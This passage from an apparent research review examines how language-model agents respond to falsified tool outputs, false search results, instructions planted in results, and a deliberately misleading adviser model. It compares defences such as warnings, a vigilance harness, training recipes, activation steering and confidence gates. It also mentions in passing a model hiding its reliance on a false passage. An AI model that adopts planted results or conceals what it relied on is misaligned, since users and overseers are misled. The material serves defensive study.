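With the checklist, the two larger Claude models trusted impossible statistics much less, but they also trusted valid ones less. Every model that became less trusting of impossible statistics also became at least slightly less trusting of valid ones, so Pradhan and Goley conclude that their prompts produced blanket scepticism.

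That standard is strict and misses a real improvement. The gap between a model's trust in valid statistics and its trust in impossible ones roughly measures how well it tells them apart, and the checklist widened this gap for all six models, from an average of 0.04 to 0.18. GPT-5.4 came close to selective scepticism, as its trust fell by 0.22 for impossible statistics and by only 0.04 for valid ones. The checklist also shifted overall trust, lowering it in some models and raising it in others. For Qwen and OLMo, it raised trust in both kinds of statistics, though more in the valid ones.

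But nobody could use this checklist in practice, because writing it requires knowing the flaw in advance. The more realistic prompt, which asked only for consistent statistics, widened the average gap to about 0.09, and most of that came from Opus.

An instruction can also be selective but too weak. In the ToolGate experiments on questions about images, Liu and colleagues showed a model pictures containing a certain object, then inserted a fake detector report. The model gave a probability of 0.993 that the object was visible when the report correctly confirmed it, and 0.142 when the report falsely denied it. A prompt to distrust tool outputs that contradict the visual evidence raised the probability after a false denial to 0.461 and left the probability after a correct report almost unchanged, at 0.991.

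This is a good result by the two-number test, although the model still leaned slightly towards denying an object in plain view. But the correct reports only confirmed what the model could already see, so the prompt gave it no reason to doubt them. A harder test would use a correct report that contradicts the model's mistaken impression, such as a detector's report of a small object the model has overlooked. An instruction to distrust contradictions could easily make a model reject that report.

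### Weighing an adviser's advice

*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on only 24 tasks. Each task involved finding a safe download among websites that carried viruses, picking the best deal among listings that included a scam, or choosing which of four code changes to accept. A second model, GPT-5, knew the right answer and gave advice meant to steer the tested model either towards it or away from it. This resembles receiving a sub-agent's report, except that an ordinary sub-agent isn't trying to mislead.

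The agents could tell good advice from bad when asked. On a scale from −1 to 1, they valued a helpful adviser's proposed actions at 0.54 on average and a harmful adviser's at −0.47. But they often followed the harmful advice anyway.

Robinson and colleagues tried two remedies. One was a warning that the recommendation could be "either be helpful or manipulative", so the agent should follow it only if it seemed correct. The other was a program they call a vigilance harness, which splits the decision into separate calls to the model:

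1. One call works out which action the adviser is recommending.
2. Another estimates the value *v* of that action without seeing the adviser's arguments.
3. A third chooses an action without seeing the advice at all.
4. The program uses *v* to update its trust in the adviser, λ, by a damped version of Bayes' rule. If the two actions differ, it follows the adviser only when λ is higher than τ, an estimate of how often the agent succeeds alone.

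Step 4 is another form of the reliability-versus-confidence rule, where λ is the source's reliability and τ is the model's confidence. Hiding the adviser's arguments from the other calls is a sensible precaution because it prevents a persuasive message from influencing the judgements made in those calls.

These approximate success rates come from the average changes that Robinson and colleagues report:

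| Set-up | Harmful adviser | Helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 31% | 91% |
| Warning | 49% | 76% |
| Vigilance harness | 67% | 74% |
| No adviser | 71% | 71% |

The harness protected agents from harmful advice much better than the warning did. But it kept only about three of the 20 points that helpful advice added, so agents performed almost as though they had no adviser. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the harness is worth using when more than 32% of advisers are harmful. Ignoring every adviser is worthwhile above 33%, and the warning is worth using above 46%.

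The formula explains most of this. Trust starts at 0.5, and with the settings that Robinson and colleagues used, one favourable estimate raises it to

λ = 0.5 + 0.25*v*²

An average value estimate of 0.54 raises λ only to 0.57. If the agent succeeds 70% of the time alone, it follows a conflicting recommendation only when *v* is above about 0.89. Two of the three environments allow just one decision, so trust cannot build up. Without the damping, the same average estimate would raise λ to 0.77, enough for the agent to follow the advice, while an average harmful recommendation would lower it to 0.26. An undamped version might keep more of the benefit, since the agents' value estimates already separated good advice from bad fairly well.

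### Training on true and false returns

Further training could in principle teach a model to distinguish returns without a special prompt. Yang and colleagues tried four standard recipes on three open models:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples. They used 194 successful runs with correct search results.
- A "recovery" version added 64 successful runs in which a model resisted false results.
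- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of responses. They used 327 pairs that started from the same false result, with the response that resisted it marked as better.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model answer each question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. They used 452 questions, each with both correct and false results, and rewarded correct answers in both cases.

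The table gives the change in accuracy when tool results are correct, then the change in how often models adopt false ones, both in percentage points. With an ideal recipe, the first number would be near zero and the second would be large and negative.

| Recipe | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −1.2, −1.2 | −11.0, +12.1 | −7.2, −6.1 |
| Fine-tuning with recovery | −2.2, −4.5 | −8.9, +9.7 | −3.6, +4.4 |
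| DPO | −1.7, −4.8 | −0.7, −1.4 | −0.2, −1.1 |
| GRPO | −0.7, −2.5 | +0.2, +2.4 | 0.0, +0.8 |

DPO was the only recipe that reduced adoption in all three models, but the reductions were small, and only Qwen's was clearly larger than chance. GRPO mostly preserved accuracy but did not reliably make the models more resistant. Fine-tuning made GPT-OSS-20B both less accurate and less resistant. All the fine-tuning examples came from Qwen3-30B, so the other two models had to imitate a different model's way of working, which may explain the decline better than trust in tools does.

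GRPO's failure is the most surprising, because it rewards a model for accepting correct results and resisting false ones, which seems to be exactly what selective scepticism requires. One difficulty is that the model learns only from differences between its answers to the same question. If every search result gives the same plausible falsehood and the model doesn't know the right answer, all four of its attempts will probably fail, leaving no differences to learn from. It could learn more from mixed results, where some pages are right, but those made up only a quarter of the false-result cases. The training was also small in scale, so these results don't show that a larger effort would fail.

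A fifth method, on-policy distillation, failed badly. In this method, a model writes its own answers and a teacher model's word probabilities guide the corrections. Yang and colleagues trained Gemma-4-12B this way on three mixtures of correct and false results. Accuracy with correct results fell from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0%, while adoption rose slightly, from 79.1% to between 80.6% and 82.2%. The original model encountered the planted answer on 359 of 418 questions, but the version trained mostly on false results encountered it on only 91. Like Qwen with the compare instruction, the retrained models had apparently learned to search less, and they were no better at judging what they found.

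A reward can penalise this kind of avoidance directly. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption* (2026) describes a training set-up in which the search tool returns a fixed mixture of good and bad material whatever the model's query. A model that skips the search gets the lowest possible reward, −1. The penalty for adopting a forbidden passage, or obeying an instruction planted in the results, outweighs the reward for getting the facts right. To score well, the model therefore has to read the contaminated results and choose well among them.

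This design checks for forbidden passages in the model's final reasoning as well as in its answer, which stops a model from privately relying on a false passage and then hiding it. But the check could backfire, because a careful model may need to quote a false claim to reject it. If the automated judge mistakes quoting the claim for accepting it, training would discourage the model from writing down the conflict, and users would find it harder to learn that the sources disagreed.

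### Why reading doubt is easier than changing it

The classifiers that Yang and colleagues trained on models' activations distinguished correct from false code results almost perfectly, even when the model had accepted both. If that signal represents doubt, strengthening it should make the model more careful. Yang and colleagues tested this by steering the model. They measured the average difference between its activations after false results and after correct ones, then added a multiple of that difference to the activations while the model generated its answer. They ran the test on 100 calculations that they had not used to estimate the difference.

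In the table, a strength of 0 means no steering, and a negative strength pushes the activations in the opposite direction.

| Model | Strength | Accuracy, correct results | Adoption, false results | Accuracy, false results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 0 | 100% | 58% | 23% |
| Qwen3-30B | +0.25 | 100% | 45% | 29% |
| Qwen3-30B | +1 | 10% | 3% | 2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.5 | not tested | 29% | 36% |
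| Gemma-4-31B | 0 | 100% | 28% | 17% |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.25 | 99% | 25% | 7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | +1 | 24% | 23% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0 | 100% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.25 | 99% | 42% | 29% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +1 | 87% | 31% | 27% |

Gentle steering helped Qwen, which adopted fewer false results and lost no accuracy when the results were correct, though its six extra correct answers out of 100 could be luck. Strong steering mostly broke the models. At full strength, GPT-OSS-20B's adoption of false results fell by 15 points, but the share of runs without a usable answer rose by 18.

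Steering changes the model's activations in the same way whatever the executor returned, so it can make the model warier in general but adds no information about which results are false. Rejecting a false number also doesn't give the model the right one, so it can adopt fewer false results without becoming more accurate.

The direction that separates the two groups may not be what the model uses to decide, either. If it simply represented doubt, pushing Gemma the opposite way should have made it more trusting, but this left its adoption almost unchanged and raised its accuracy with false results from 17% to 36%.

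It is also unclear what the classifiers detected. Half of the false results had the wrong sign, but that can't explain much of the classifiers' success, because Gemma never accepted a plausibly sized result with the wrong sign and its classifier was still perfect. The rescaling that made the results false may have left other traces. For instance, multiplying an answer rounded to three decimal places by an arbitrary factor could produce extra digits that no correct run would print.

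The classifiers may instead have detected a mismatch between the tool's result and the model's own rough estimate, since these models could do most of the sums unaided. Such a signal would be useful, but it would measure disagreement rather than falsehood, so it should be just as strong when a correct result contradicts a model's mistaken estimate. Researchers could check this by testing the classifiers on correct results for sums that the model gets wrong. They could also use faulty programs that nobody has tampered with, like the one that miscounted the tenant's notice period.

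The signal may disappear in more complicated settings. Pradhan and Goley trained similar classifiers to recognise valid statistics. The classifiers worked when a model saw one claim but did little better than chance when the model had to combine four sources, which is closer to what happens with a search result.

If the signal does prove reliable, a developer could use it to trigger a check instead of steering the model. The software would monitor the activations and request an independent calculation only when the classifier flagged a result. Most correct results would be unaffected, which steering can't achieve.

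### Gates based on the model's confidence

A gate is a program outside the model that decides when the model should trust or call a tool. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu and colleagues built one for the mathematics models that often ignored correct output from their own code. It needs no training and works like this:

1. When the model has written a program, the gate looks up how probable the model's top choice was for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the code.
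2. It takes the geometric mean of those probabilities as a confidence score.
3. If the score is at least 0.96, the gate adds a sentence to the model's reasoning that expresses great confidence in the code and tells it to believe the result.
4. If the score is lower, the added sentence expresses no confidence and suggests improving the code or rethinking the approach.

The geometric mean makes the score sensitive to a few doubtful tokens. A 100-token program with 96 tokens at a probability of 0.99 and four at 0.5 scores 0.963 and passes, but one more token at 0.5 would lower the score to 0.957 and the program would fail.

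The gate raised average accuracy for all eight models, by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points, and the models ignored correct output less often. Thresholds from 0.93 to 0.98 worked about equally well. When Xu and colleagues set the threshold so low that every program passed, accuracy fell considerably, so the score carries useful information and the benefit doesn't come merely from telling models to trust their code.

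Overall accuracy is a fairer measure here than in experiments with planted errors. The wrong outputs came from the models' own faulty programs and occurred at their natural rate, so overall accuracy already balances the harm of accepting wrong outputs against the harm of rejecting correct ones.

However, the gate measures the quality of the request, not of the tool. The executor in these experiments worked properly, so a good program was enough to guarantee a good result. With Yang and colleagues' falsified executor, a simple, confidently written program would still score well, and the gate would lead the model to accept a false number. The gate could also miss the tenant's error, because a program that adds two calendar months may be just as easy to write as one that adds 60 days.

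For the same reason, the method would transfer badly to search. A model can be very sure how to phrase a query about notice periods, but that confidence is not evidence that the page it finds is current. Xu and colleagues tested only code executors and left search engines for future work.

Confidence scores can also become less informative during training. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the perplexity of models' decisions about calling tools. Perplexity is low when a model finds its own text predictable. Before training, correct decisions tended to have lower perplexity than wrong ones. After ordinary GRPO training, the model was often just as confident in its wrong decisions. The paper's method, TRUST, restored much of the difference by training the model to be less certain when it was wrong, which is also the aim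 of calibration rewards. This loss isn't inevitable, since the mathematics models that Xu and colleagues used still had useful scores after reinforcement learning. But a developer should recheck a threshold such as 0.96 after each round of training.

### Deciding before the tool runs

ToolGate acts earlier, deciding whether a proposed call should run. Liu and colleagues chose this partly because a bad result is hard to undo once a model has read it. They had a language model judge a sample of calls. In 309 of these, the tool was wrong and the agent's current answer was right, and the agent then switched to a wrong answer in 43 (14%). That rate is a rough estimate, since two rounds of judging disagreed on at least one rating for 35% of the calls.

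The gate is a simple statistical classifier. It receives the question, the agent's work so far and the proposed call, but not the image or the tool's output. Liu and colleagues trained it on past runs, counting a call as worth making only if it changed a wrong answer to a right one in a run that ended correctly. This rule misses calls whose benefit comes later, so the gate learns to skip many calls.

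| Agent and gate | Accuracy | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B, no gate | 70.8% | 2.73 |
| Gate trained on other question sets | 71.2% | 1.00 |
| Gate trained on similar questions | 72.5% | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, no gate | 75.2% | 1.34 |
| Gate trained on other question sets | 75.3% | 0.20 |

The larger model kept its average accuracy with very few tool calls, but its accuracy fell by 1.4 and 1.2 points on two sets of high-resolution images, where tools that crop and magnify are most likely to matter. A gate that blocks misleading results will also block some that the model needs.

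Asking the agent to make the same decision worked much worse. When Liu and colleagues told the smaller model to judge whether each call was worth making, it made 5.88 calls per question and its accuracy fell to 60.0%. Telling it to use tools sparingly only reduced calls to 2.40 per question and lowered accuracy by a percentage point.

Much of the gate's advantage came from information about which tool the agent was trying to use. A version given only that information reached 72.1% accuracy with 1.34 calls per question. Some tools were less useful to this agent than others, and a record of past runs was enough to show which.
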